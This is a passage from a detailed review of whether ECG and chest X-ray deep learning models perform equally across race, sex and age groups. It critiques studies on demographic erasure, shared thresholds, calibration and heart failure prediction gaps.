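| 40 to 60 | RAD-DINO | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black | BiomedCLIP | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Black | RAD-DINO | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Erasure reduced the gaps for younger patients while lowering AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. It probably helped partly because serious findings are rarer in young people, so a model that encodes age is more likely to classify a young person's X-ray as normal. The evidence for race is weaker, since the gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO and the apparent improvement with BiomedCLIP could be due to chance. Among patients aged 80 and over, erasure with BiomedCLIP moved the underdiagnosis rate from 2.7 points below that of the comparison group to 3.5 points above it.

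After linear erasure, a non-linear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUC of 0.994. The diagnostic layers in this experiment were also non-linear, so they may have used some of the remaining information. If a gap persists after linear erasure, the attribute may still be contributing to it.

A loss of accuracy after erasure is also ambiguous. The model may have been using the attribute to predict the disease, or erasure may have removed signs of the disease, because the disease and the attribute can affect the same features. Sharma tried to separate these explanations by pairing each patient who had a disease with a healthy person of the same sex and a similar age. Age and sex cannot help to predict the diagnosis in these pairs, so if erasure still reduces accuracy by more than a control erasure does, it must be removing signs of the disease.

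Sharma applied the test to six models for eye photographs or chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex reduced the AUC of every model, by as much as 0.09 for one glaucoma dataset, where the loss disappeared after matching on age. For detecting an enlarged heart on X-rays, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well. Sharma concludes that all six models had relied on demographic shortcuts.

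This conclusion is more secure for the X-rays than for the eye photographs. To check the matched test, Sharma added an artificial disease signal along the age direction. In the X-ray data, the test then measured an extra loss of at least 0.010. In the eye data, the weaker of two added signals raised the total loss from erasure from 0.022 to 0.081, but the test measured an extra loss of only 0.004. Sharma treats anything below 0.005 as too small to count, so the test could have missed a fairly large biological overlap between glaucoma and ageing.

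### Attempts to remove demographics from ECG models

Ibrahimi, Rivolta and Sassi (2024) ran the closest ECG experiment to a shortcut test in *Adversarial Multitask Learning Reduces the Correlation Between Age and Deep Learning Predictions*. They trained a network to distinguish 1,695 patients who had had a heart attack from 7,735 healthy people, and it was right 87% of the time. An extra layer could also predict age from the network's internal representation, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and real age.

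The researchers then retrained the shared layers to make the age predictions worse. When they did this by increasing the squared error, the correlation between predicted and actual age changed to −0.78. The network now predicted low ages for older people and high ages for younger people, so anyone who reversed the predictions could still estimate age. Penalising correlation in either direction instead brought it to −0.03. Accuracy in detecting heart attacks was 85%, slightly lower than before.

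This does not prove that the age information was gone. The researchers kept the age-predicting layer fixed while they changed the layers beneath it, so a newly trained probe might have found the same information in another form. They also did not compare error rates between older and younger patients, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the change made the diagnoses fairer.

Morcillo and colleagues tried to separate demographic information from the rest of the ECG instead of deleting it. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the tracing from them. They divided the list into parts reserved for sex, age, and the person's inherited tendency towards long or short QT, QRS and PR intervals. A final part, called z-rest, holds the remaining information.

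They trained the autoencoder on ECGs from 40,039 healthy UK Biobank volunteers. They measured inherited tendencies with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants. Because these effects are faint, they trained the genetic parts of the network only on people in the highest and lowest 5% of each score, and the rest of the network on everyone.

| Target | Result from the part reserved for it |
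|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.971 |
| Age | Average error 5.5 years |
| Polygenic score for the QT interval | AUC 0.865 |
| Polygenic score for QRS duration | AUC 0.785 |
| Polygenic score for the PR interval | AUC 0.801 |

The separation seems to have worked well for sex, which the age part could predict no better than chance. The result for age is less impressive than it looks because UK Biobank volunteers are close in age. In the earlier study of the Mayo age network, guessing the average age for everyone would have been wrong by only about six years. Age information that the autoencoder failed to detect could therefore remain in z-rest.

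Morcillo and colleagues hope z-rest will help networks avoid mistaking normal variation for disease, but they have not yet tested it on a diagnosis. Using it could make some diagnoses less accurate. If ageing and heart disease both lengthen the P wave, for example, moving that feature into the age part would also remove a sign of disease from z-rest. A diagnostic network might then need the age part as well, which would restore the information the researchers had tried to separate.

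The autoencoder also had no part for race or genetic ancestry, and the genetic scores cannot substitute for either. No published ECG study appears to have changed how strongly a diagnostic network encodes race and then counted the missed diagnoses in each group.

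## Accuracy across groups in detecting existing heart disease

No experiment has varied how strongly an ECG network encodes race, so the best evidence comes from testing finished networks on each group separately. The main test of this kind, *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that the Mayo Clinic's network for detecting a low ejection fraction had similar AUCs in five racial and ethnic groups. Later studies of low ejection fraction have mostly had similar results. There is much less evidence on other heart diseases, and for several of them the networks are less accurate in older patients.

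### The Mayo study of low ejection fraction

The researchers had trained this network on 44,959 patients, 96.2% of whom were non-Hispanic white. Among the 52,870 test patients, it detected weak hearts no less accurately in other racial and ethnic groups than in white patients, even though such uneven training data might well have made it less accurate for those groups.

| Group | Patients tested | AUC | Likely number with the condition | Margin of error in the AUC |
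|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44,524 | 0.931 | 3,470 | ±0.01 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 | 50 | ±0.05 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 | 43 | ±0.04 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 | 26 | ±0.07 |
| American Indian | 223 | 0.938 | 17 | ±0.08 |

The last two columns are estimates from a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, based on the assumption that 7.8% of each group had a low ejection fraction, the rate in the original Mayo study.

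The study's separate race network identified Black and white patients well above chance, so their ECGs differed enough for a network to detect. The diagnostic network still ranked patients about equally well in every group. This is the main evidence that a racial signal in the ECG need not make a diagnosis less accurate for some groups.

About 1,700 of the training patients were not recorded as non-Hispanic white, and the network might have learned from them how to rank patients in other groups. To check this, the researchers trained another version on only the non-Hispanic white patients. Its AUC was at least 0.930 in every group, so the network did not need examples from a group to rank that group's patients well.

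A low ejection fraction may be an unusually favourable case for accuracy across groups. It leaves such strong traces in the ECG that Hughes and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.86 with only five ordinary measurements. The differences in timing between racial groups are small by comparison. The labels also came from echocardiograms, which are more reliable than diagnosis codes. Results could differ for a disease with fainter signs or less reliable labels.

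### What small groups can hide

The 651 Black patients included about 50 cases, so the true AUC for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. The results make a very large gap in accuracy between groups unlikely, but the study could have missed a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

If the true AUC were 0.89 for Black patients and 0.93 for white patients, the scores followed bell curves, and a clinic accepted false alarms in 14% of healthy people in each group, the network would miss about 25% of Black patients and 15% of white patients with a low ejection fraction. The uncertainty is even greater for Hispanic and American Indian patients.

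Groups with equal AUCs can also have different error rates at a shared threshold, and the Mayo network's threshold worked poorly in Russia. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* tested the network on 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69 in two Russian cities. The AUC was 0.82, lower than at Mayo but still far above chance. At the original threshold, however, the network found only 26.9% of the people with a low ejection fraction, compared with 86.3% at Mayo.

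Only 0.6% of the Russian participants had the condition, so a sensitivity of 26.9% means the network detected about 7 of 26 cases. The lower AUC explains part of the drop in sensitivity. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.82 would give a sensitivity of about 59% at Mayo's false-alarm rate of 14%. The rest of the drop came from the threshold, which was so high for this population that only 2.6% of people without the condition had a false alarm. The Russians came from the general population, while the Mayo patients had all had an echocardiogram as part of their care, so milder disease is a more likely explanation than ethnicity. The AUC alone does not show that the network missed nearly three-quarters of the cases.

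### One threshold at four American hospitals

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial version of the Mayo network on 13,960 patients in Boston, New York, Rapid City and Salt Lake City, using a threshold fixed in advance. This version screens for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, rather than 35%, and reports only a positive or negative result. It detected 84.5% of the cases and correctly gave a negative result for 83.6% of the other patients.

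Of the patients, 1,371 were Black and 716 were American Indian or Alaska Native, far more than in the earlier Mayo test. Carter and colleagues found no significant difference in performance by race or sex.

This is reassuring, but the statistical test could overlook the kind of difference that a shared threshold creates. It compares diagnostic odds ratios, which are the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Suppose the network has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75% in one group. The odds of a positive result are 9 to 1 with the disease and 1 to 3 without it, so the ratio is 27. In another group, the sensitivity is 75% and the specificity is 90%. The odds are now 3 to 1 and 1 to 9, and the ratio is again 27. The test would find no difference, although the network misses 10% of cases in the first group and 25% in the second.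 Carter and colleagues provide the number of missed cases in each group in a supplement, and these counts are a more direct measure.

The test did detect a difference by age, with a diagnostic odds ratio of 43.4 for patients in their fifties, 25.8 for those under 40 and 16.3 for those aged 80 or over. The network missed more cases among the youngest patients and raised more false alarms among the oldest. It would produce this pattern if it used age as a shortcut. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that other illnesses may obscure the signs of a weak heart in the youngest and oldest patients, though both explanations could be true.

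The software gave no result for 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs, which came in equal numbers from four hospitals. It rejected most of these because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. It rejected 1,283 ECGs (32%) from Montefiore in New York, but only 1% from the Boston hospital. Montefiore also had the largest proportions of Black patients (29%) and Hispanic patients (31%) in the final data. If hospitals used the software with these machine settings, Black and Hispanic patients would probably go without a result more often than white patients, even if the network were equally accurate for everyone it could assess. When Carter and colleagues counted every rejected ECG as an error, overall sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%.

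Anumana, which licensed the algorithm from Mayo, paid for the study. Four of the authors work for Anumana, and several Mayo authors could profit from sales. Mayo controlled the data, and Anumana took no part in the analysis. Hakim, Lee and colleagues report in *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice* that another network had similar accuracy, with a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0%, and that its results were consistent across demographic groups.

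### Training on one sex or one race

In *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (2026), Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately created unbalanced training data to see how much harm it would do. They pretrained a foundation model on 983,200 unlabelled ECGs, then used labelled ECGs from three American health systems to adapt it to detect an ejection fraction below 40%.

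They trained one version of the model on men only, one on women only and one on both. They trained other versions on white patients only, non-white patients only or a mixture. The training sets were all the same size, and every version was tested on the same 8,963 patients. The table gives the AUCs for the versions whose training data differed by race.

| Test patients | Trained on white patients | Trained on non-white patients | Trained on both |
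|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Black | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Asian | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| Other | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The version trained only on white patients had a slightly higher AUC for Black patients than either of the other versions. Mixed training seemed to help a little for Asian patients.

The results by sex were also close. The version trained on men had an AUC of 0.891 for men and 0.882 for women, while the version trained on women had an AUC of 0.858 for men and 0.864 for women, so it was less accurate even for women. A low ejection fraction seems to have been more common in the men, so the male training set probably contained more examples of it, and the number of examples may have mattered more than the patients' sex.

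The pretraining data, however, were not skewed. They included a large Brazilian archive and ECGs from a Boston hospital, so the "men-only" version had already processed many women's ECGs before training on labelled ones. The experiment therefore shows that a skewed set of labelled ECGs did little harm after broad pretraining, but not that a model could do without women's ECGs altogether. The Mayo network trained only on white patients is a stricter test of whether a model can do without ECGs from other racial groups.

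Hsieh and colleagues also report similar sensitivities and specificities across groups, but these figures probably do not come from a single threshold. The version trained on white patients missed 16.8% of cases in all the test data, yet only 13.6% to 15.8% in each of the four racial groups that make up those data. With one threshold, the overall rate would have to lie between the lowest and highest group rates. The researchers may have chosen the best threshold for each group separately, which would hide differences that would appear in a clinic using one threshold.

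The published margins of error also look too small. For Asian patients, the AUC is 0.907, with an interval from 0.902 to 0.911. The reported results imply that only about 90 of the 925 Asian patients had a low ejection fraction, and with so few cases the margin should be about ±0.04. The published intervals may describe how much the results changed when the researchers repeated the training, which is different from the uncertainty caused by having few cases.

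Hsieh and colleagues also tested the model on a public dataset from Columbia University, in which 17% of patients were Black and 30% Hispanic. The AUCs for the versions that differed by race ranged from 0.822 to 0.917, a much wider spread than in the table. In the original test data, a third of the patients were in the "other" category, which could hide differences between the groups within it.

Four of the twelve authors work for Carelog, a California company. Another, Antonis Armoundas, is the senior author of the Mass General Brigham study that predicted race from the ECG. The paper suggests that regulators might reconsider strict requirements for demographic balance in training data. Relaxing them would make development cheaper for any company. This suggestion goes further than the evidence. The authors warn against applying their results to other diseases without testing, and note that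 similar AUCs do not guarantee similar calibration or error rates.

### Valve disease

A network for detecting valve disease was less accurate in older people. Mihan and colleagues describe a test of it by Elias and colleagues (2022) on 77,163 patients at three New York hospitals. The network was designed to detect a narrowed aortic valve and leaks in the aortic and mitral valves. Its AUC was 0.81 in people aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those aged 81 or over.

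Part of this gap may come from the width of the age ranges. Valve disease becomes more common with age, so among people aged 18 to 60 a network can gain accuracy just by scoring a 60-year-old's ECG higher than a 20-year-old's. Age helps much less in distinguishing between people over 80. The oldest patients also have more diseases that change the ECG, which could make a faulty valve harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, a doctor who assumed that the AUC of 0.81 applied to an 85-year-old would be trusting the network too much.

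Mihan and colleagues also say that this network did worse in Black patients than in white patients, but the figures they cite do not establish this. They give the "prevalence detected" as 4.4% in Black patients and 10% in white patients. These percentages seem to describe either how common valve disease was in each group or how often the network flagged it. If valve disease was less common in the Black patients, a lower figure for them would be correct.

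Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025) ran the best cross-country test of a network for detecting valve disease, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*. They developed a network for leaking heart valves at a Shanghai hospital where nearly every patient was Asian, then tested it on 34,214 outpatients in Boston, 69% of whom were white and 13% Black.

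| Leaking valve | AUC in Shanghai | AUC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Mitral | 0.893 | 0.777 |
| Aortic | 0.845 | 0.751 |
| Tricuspid | 0.910 | 0.805 |

The network was clearly less accurate in Boston, where the patients were six years older on average and more likely to have been referred for specialist care. These differences probably explain more of the drop than ethnicity does. Liang and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups within Boston. If the network had failed there because it was trained only on Asian patients, it should have been more accurate for Boston's Asian patients than for the others.

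This argument has two weaknesses. The Boston data included only 1,634 Asian patients, some of whom presumably had no Chinese ancestry, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. The comparison of ethnic groups also used the C-index for predicting a future leaking valve, rather than the AUC for detecting an existing one. Still, the results suggest that differences between hospitals may deserve more concern than differences between racial groups. Moving from one hospital to another lowered the AUC by about 0.1 for all three valves, more than any racial gap in the Mayo or Hsieh studies.

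### Amyloidosis in Hispanic patients

Cardiac amyloidosis is a build-up of abnormal protein that stiffens the heart muscle, and doctors often diagnose it late. In *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram*, Harmon, Mangold and colleagues (2023) tested a Mayo network designed to detect the disease. The test included 440 patients with the disease and 6,600 without it, matched by age and sex.

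The overall AUC was 0.84. It was 0.85 for men and 0.83 for women. It was at least 0.81 for white patients, Black patients and patients of other races, but only 0.66 for Hispanic patients.

Despite the low AUC for Hispanic patients, we can't tell from this study whether the network works less well for them, because only eight had amyloidosis. Moving just one of those eight from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 0.125. The 95% interval runs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.90, which is better than the network's overall result. The original training data were 93.4% white, so they would not have helped the network learn about Hispanic patients.

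The results for different types of ECG may be more informative. The AUC was 0.92 in patients whose ECGs had low voltage, a typical sign of amyloidosis, but only 0.75 in patients with a thickened left ventricle. Black adults meet the ECG criteria for a thickened ventricle more often than white adults do. If the network is generally less accurate on such ECGs, it could make more errors in Black patients even without encoding race. The AUC for Black patients does not suggest a large problem, but 91.3% of the patients were white, so this estimate is also uncertain.

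### Arrhythmias and heart attacks

There is little evidence on whether automatic arrhythmia detection works equally well across racial groups. Sartor and colleagues searched three medical databases and found 12 suitable studies, covering 503,573 patients from every populated continent. None was designed mainly to compare accuracy by race or ethnicity.

Sartor and colleagues consider it plausible that traditional software is safer for obvious arrhythmias, because a rule that looks for irregular beats has no training data from which to learn a racial pattern. But they note that researchers have rarely tested this, and that early results suggest some differences in performance for particular diagnoses. They recommend that studies report race and ethnicity along with age, sex, height and weight. Height and weight matter because a racial gap might disappear once researchers compare people of similar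 build.

*Mapping Algorithmic Bias in AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Interpretation Across the AI Life Cycle*, the plan for a 2026 review, reports that heart attack detection tools trained mostly on white men have done worse in women and people of African descent. It cites earlier work but doesn't give the size of the gap. The claim is plausible, given how much normal ST segments vary by sex and race, but the gap still needs to be measured in the people the tools are meant to serve.

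Large general-purpose models provide better evidence on age and sex. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes two models, DeepECG-SL and DeepECG-SSL, that can each identify 77 ECG findings. DeepECG-SL was trained on about a million labelled ECGs from 184,210 patients. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (Naeem, 2026) reports that the models' sensitivity differed by less than 10 percentage points across sexes and age groups, and their false-positive rate by less than 2. A difference in sensitivity of nearly 10 points would still mean almost 10 more missed cases per 100 people with a condition in one group than in another.

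Naeem also cites CaMPNet, a model that uses the ECG and the patient's age and sex to detect 13 cardiovascular diseases. Its AUC was almost the same for men (0.846) and women (0.843), but fell from 0.884 in the youngest quarter of patients to 0.811 in the oldest. This age gap is similar to the one in valve disease, and including age as an input did not prevent it.

### A model designed to equalise accuracy

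Naeem's own model, DA-GAT-v2, uses the patient's age and sex to adjust how it processes the ECG. It represents the 12 leads as points joined by connections of varying strength. Age and sex affect the strength of these connections and the weight of individual features inside the network. A long QT interval, for instance, could then count differently in a woman than in a man.

Naeem also adds a penalty to the usual training loss for differences between men and women in the model's sensitivity or false-positive rate. The penalty starts at zero and increases gradually, so that the model first learns to recognise disease and then learns to make its errors more equal between the sexes.

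Naeem trained the model on PTB-XL, the German collection, to recognise normal ECGs and four broad types of abnormality. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The last column shows the largest difference between men and women in either sensitivity or false-positive rate, in percentage points.

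| Model | F1, men | F1, women | Largest difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 0.899 | 0.761 | 21.3 |
| Network trained to hide age and sex | 0.846 | 0.812 | 9.2 |
| DA-GAT-v2 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 4.2 |

Hiding age and sex made the errors more equal, partly by making the model worse for men. DA-GAT-v2 performed better for both sexes. Its penalty and feature adjustments both seem to have helped, since the largest difference between groups rose to 12.3 points without the penalty and to 7.6 without the feature adjustments. On 10,646 ECGs from a Chinese hospital, which Naeem did not use for training, the largest difference was 4.4 points. The model was still least accurate in women over 75, with an F1 score of 0.868, compared with 0.911 in men under 40.

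If these results hold up, they support the idea that a model can be fairer when it uses demographic information openly. But the published figures contain errors. The paper gives an overall F1 score of 0.895, which should be the average of the five category scores, but that average is 0.858. It also lists 9,514 normal ECGs in a test set of 3,226 recordings. The ordinary network's large gap between men and women is also suspicious, because CaMPNet and the networks for low ejection fraction showed little or no difference. If the ordinary network was a weak comparison model, the improvement would be exaggerated.

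The model's accuracy across racial groups is also untested, because neither the German nor the Chinese dataset records patients' race or ethnicity. Naeem warns that good results in both countries are not evidence of equal accuracy across these groups, and proposes testing the model next on MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large public collection from Boston that records race.

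## Accuracy across groups in predicting heart failure, and attempts to close the gaps

Predicting who will develop heart failure is harder than detecting a heart that already pumps weakly, and the results are less even across groups. A Stanford network was about equally accurate for four racial and ethnic groups when all ages were combined, but much less accurate for Black patients under 40. Retraining the network in several ways did not close this gap. Using separate thresholds identified more of the missed cases but could not improve the network's ranking of patients. In a later study, a pretrained model had a smaller racial gap than an ordinary network but was less accurate for every group.

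### The Stanford study

Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure within five years. They used 88,084 ECGs for training and tested the network on 160,312 others, one per patient. All came from routine care at Stanford between 2008 and 2018, and patients reported their own race and ethnicity. The published version reports 59,817 new cases of heart failure in 326,518 patient encounters. The detailed subgroup figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

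The AUC was 0.78 for women and 0.77 for men. Age made a much larger difference, with an AUC of 0.80 in patients under 40 and 0.66 in those over 80. Kaur and colleagues think the ECGs of healthy and diseased people differ more clearly at younger ages. Race made almost no difference overall, but differences appeared when the researchers looked at each age group separately.

| Group | AUC, all ages | AUC, under 40 (95% interval) | Patients under 40 | Number who developed heart failure |
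|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) | 10,095 | 877 |
| Hispanic | 0.79 | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 5,939 | 504 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 3,018 | 237 |
| Black | 0.78 | 0.69 (0.64–0.75) | 1,232 | 127 |

The difference between young Black and young white patients is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers compared many subgroups.

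The gap was largest among women. For Black women under 40 the AUC was 0.69, well below that of other young women, while the racial differences among young men were not statistically significant. The network probably did about as poorly for young Black men, since the AUC for young Black men and women together was also 0.69. The gap was probably wider among women because the network was more accurate for other young women than for other young men. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 61 of the 713 young Black women developed heart failure, and the interval for their AUC runs from 0.62 to 0.77.

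### How the overall figures hid the gap

An AUC for all ages compares every patient who developed heart failure with every patient who did not. Of the 6,137 Black patients in the test data, 1,446 developed heart failure, but only 127 of them were under 40. Pairs in which both patients were under 40 made up about 2% of the comparisons. If the network had ranked these pairs as well as it ranked young white patients, the AUC for all Black patients would have risen by only about 0.002. Many of the other pairs contain people of different ages, and a network can often rank those correctly by recognising which ECG is the older person's.

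Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram-based prediction of heart failure*, combined five studies, found an average AUC of 0.76 and concluded that there was "minimal ethnic disparity". Their comparison of ethnic groups used the Stanford study's AUCs for all ages together, so it could not show the gap in younger patients.

In *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, Karabayir and Akbilgic (2025) argue that ECG networks transfer well between populations. Their main example is a network trained on ARIC study participants to predict heart failure within ten years. Its AUC was 0.76 in other ARIC participants, 0.77 in an American study that also included Hispanic and Chinese American people, and 0.77 in Memphis patients, 54% of whom were Black. Two conventional risk scores had lower AUCs in the Memphis patients, 0.72 and 0.71.

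These results are good evidence that the network transferred better than the conventional scores. But each AUC covers a whole study population, and the average age ranged from 54 to 64, so few participants would have been under 40. The frequency of heart failure ranged from 4% to 26% across the three populations, and similar AUCs do not show that the predicted risks were accurate in each.

Newer networks are more accurate overall. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Analysis to Predict Incident Heart Failure* (2026) describes ECG2HF, a publicly available network that predicted ten-year risk with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86 at three Boston hospitals. The test patients were aged 30 to 79, so an overall AUC could hide a problem in the youngest patients, as it did at Stanford.

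### Possible causes of the gap

Kaur and colleagues suggest that harmless ECG patterns common in Black women may have caused errors in the predictions of a network trained mostly on white patients. They show the ECG of a young Black woman who had inverted T waves and a high risk score but did not develop heart failure, and that of another who had a low score but did. These examples illustrate the idea but cannot show how often such patterns cause errors.

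The network also had few cases to learn from. If the training data had the same mix of patients as the test data, they included only about 70 young Black patients who developed heart failure. This shortage would matter most if the early signs of heart failure, or the normal ECG, differed between groups.

Missed diagnoses could make the gap look larger than it is. Kaur and colleagues cite evidence that doctors in outpatient clinics may overlook heart failure more often in Black patients and in women. If the network gives a high score to a woman with undiagnosed heart failure, the correct prediction counts as a false positive. Giving everyone in a sample of young patients an echocardiogram would show how much of the gap comes from missed diagnoses.

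### Risk estimates that were too low

The network also underestimated the risk of heart failure in Black patients, especially women. Its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies best in Asian and white patients.

Differences in how often each group develops heart failure may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues report in the published study that 23.5% of Black patients developed it, compared with 19.0% of white, 18.6% of Asian and 17.5% of Hispanic patients. The preprint's figures show the ages at which Black and white patients differed most.

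| Age | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 8.6% | 7.0% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| 40 to 60 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 24.2% | 12.2% |
| 60 to 80 | 29.0% | 17.6% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Over 80 | 42.3% | 36.2% | 50.0% | 40.1% |

Between the ages of 40 and 60, Black women developed heart failure 2.5 times as often as white women. Unless the ECG fully reflects whatever causes this difference, a network trained mostly on white patients will tend to underestimate Black women's risk. Under 40, the rates are much closer, and the main problem is that the network does poorly at ranking Black patients by risk. The network therefore seems to have two separate faults, and correcting the risk estimates would not necessarily fix the ranking.

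How the researchers selected patients makes the calibration result less certain. They counted patients as free of heart failure only if the records covered at least five years, but counted a patient who developed it after one year as a case immediately. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop heart failure and half of the other 950 move to another hospital system within five years. The study would then include 50 cases among 525 patients, or 9.5% instead of 5%. If healthy Black patients left Stanford's records more often than healthy white patients, this would inflate the observed rate of heart failure more for Black patients, and the network would appear to underestimate their risk. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that loss of follow-up may have differed between groups.

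The preprint is also inconsistent about Black men. Its results section reports that risk was underestimated in Black patients generally, but its discussion describes overestimation as most prominent in Black and Hispanic men. The evidence of underestimation is therefore stronger for Black women than for Black men.

### Retraining the network

Kaur and colleagues tried four ways of changing the training data or the network's inputs.

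| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of patients from the four racial and ethnic groups | The gap under 40 remained, and the AUCs did not improve |
| A separate network for each racial or ethnic group | No improvement |
| A separate network for each age group | The differences between age groups remained |
| Race or ethnicity, age and sex as extra inputs | No significant improvement in any group; the racial gap under 40 narrowed, partly because accuracy fell in the other groups |

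To balance the data, the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 27,176 ECGs, or about 6,800 per group. The network therefore trained on fewer ECGs from white, Hispanic and Asian patients, but no additional ones from young Black patients, so the first result does not show that representation is unimportant. A better test would add several thousand young Black patients to the original training data.

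Training a separate network for each group has a similar drawback. The network for Black patients could learn only from their ECGs, perhaps 3,400 of them, though other patients' ECGs might also have helped. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of balancing or splitting the data from the effects of having less of it.

The researchers added demographic information in two ways. In early fusion, the network received it alongside the 12 leads, for instance as a thirteenth row containing 0 for men and 1 for women. In late fusion, the network first reduced the ECG to a short list of numbers, then combined that list with the demographic information before the final layers.

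Adding race and sex as inputs can easily correct an underestimated risk. For example, the network could learn to raise every young Black woman's score by the same amount. But this would not change the order of their scores, so the AUC within the group would stay the same. To improve the ranking, the network would have to learn that a feature such as an inverted T wave has a different meaning in young Black women. With only about 70 cases among young Black patients in the training data, it may not have had enough examples to learn this.

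### Separate thresholds for each group

Kaur and colleagues had more success when they left the network unchanged and adjusted the threshold. They chose thresholds with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of cases that the network finds. The best single threshold for all patients was a predicted risk of 0.20. The researchers divided patients into 32 groups by race or ethnicity, sex and age, and found the best threshold for each. The group thresholds ranged from 0.10 for Black and Hispanic men over 80 to 0.30 for Asian men under 40.

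For Black women under 40, the best threshold was 0.15. Using it instead of 0.20 raised recall by 21 percentage points, precision by 3 points and the F1 score by 11 points. The group had 61 cases, so the network found about 13 more women who went on to develop heart failure.

A lower threshold classifies more patients as positive but doesn't change their scores or ranking. It can find more cases only among patients ranked further down, where it will usually flag more healthy people too. The table shows the size of this increase in false positives for AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69, the values for white and Black patients under 40, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

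| Share of future cases found | Healthy people flagged, AUC 0.80 | Healthy people flagged, AUC 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 17% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 80% | 36% | 56% |

If a clinic set its thresholds to find 60% of future heart failure cases among both young Black and young white patients, it would flag one in three healthy young Black patients but only about one in six healthy young white patients. Only ranking patients by risk more accurately could reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

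The rise in precision for young Black women is therefore odd. Among Black men under 40, the same change of threshold lowered precision by 8 points, as expected. Precision can rise only if heart failure was more common in women who scored between 0.15 and 0.20 than in those who scored above 0.20. This could be chance, because the numbers are small, or another sign that the network ranks these women poorly.

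The improvements may also be smaller in practice. Kaur and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same patients they used to measure the benefit. None of the 32 groups had a lower F1 score with its own threshold, but this method would produce that result even if some of the gains were due to chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* used a safer method for chest X-rays, fixing the thresholds on one set of patients and counting missed diagnoses in another.

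F1 is a questionable basis for choosing thresholds, because it gives precision and recall equal weight and depends on how common the disease is. Half of the 96 Black men over 80 developed heart failure. A network that flagged all 96 would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a respectable F1 score of 0.67, without distinguishing the men who developed heart failure from those who didn't. The low threshold for this group may mainly reflect how common heart failure was among them.

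Choosing thresholds by F1 also raised them for some of the largest groups. For white women aged 60 to 80, the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.25, and recall fell by 12 points. If we apply the changes in recall to the number of cases in each group, the model with separate thresholds would find about 145 more cases among Black patients and about 770 fewer among white patients, mostly in exchange for fewer false alarms. A hospital that cared more about missed cases would not want this result. Kaur and colleagues recommend that users decide how much weight to give missed cases and false alarms.

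A better reason for separate thresholds is that the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. If 20% of Black women with a score of 0.15 develop heart failure, a threshold of 0.15 for them and 0.20 for groups whose scores match their actual risk would offer follow-up at the same risk. Recalibrating the scores would have the same effect. Either method requires enough patients to estimate the risk in each group, and using race in such a rule raises legal questions.

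### A smaller gap with lower accuracy

Making a network's accuracy more equal across groups does not necessarily benefit patients. An example is Patel and colleagues' study of patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. They compared an ordinary residual network with two versions of ECG-FM, one pretrained on unlabelled ECGs and one that started from random weights. The racial gap in the table is the largest difference in C-index between white, Black and Asian patients.

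| Model | C-index, all patients | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| ECG-FM, pretrained | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| ECG-FM, not pretrained | 0.789 | 0.055 |

The difference between men and women was below 0.009 for every model. The pretrained model was the fairest if judged only by the racial gap, but the ordinary network ranked patients more accurately in all three racial groups.

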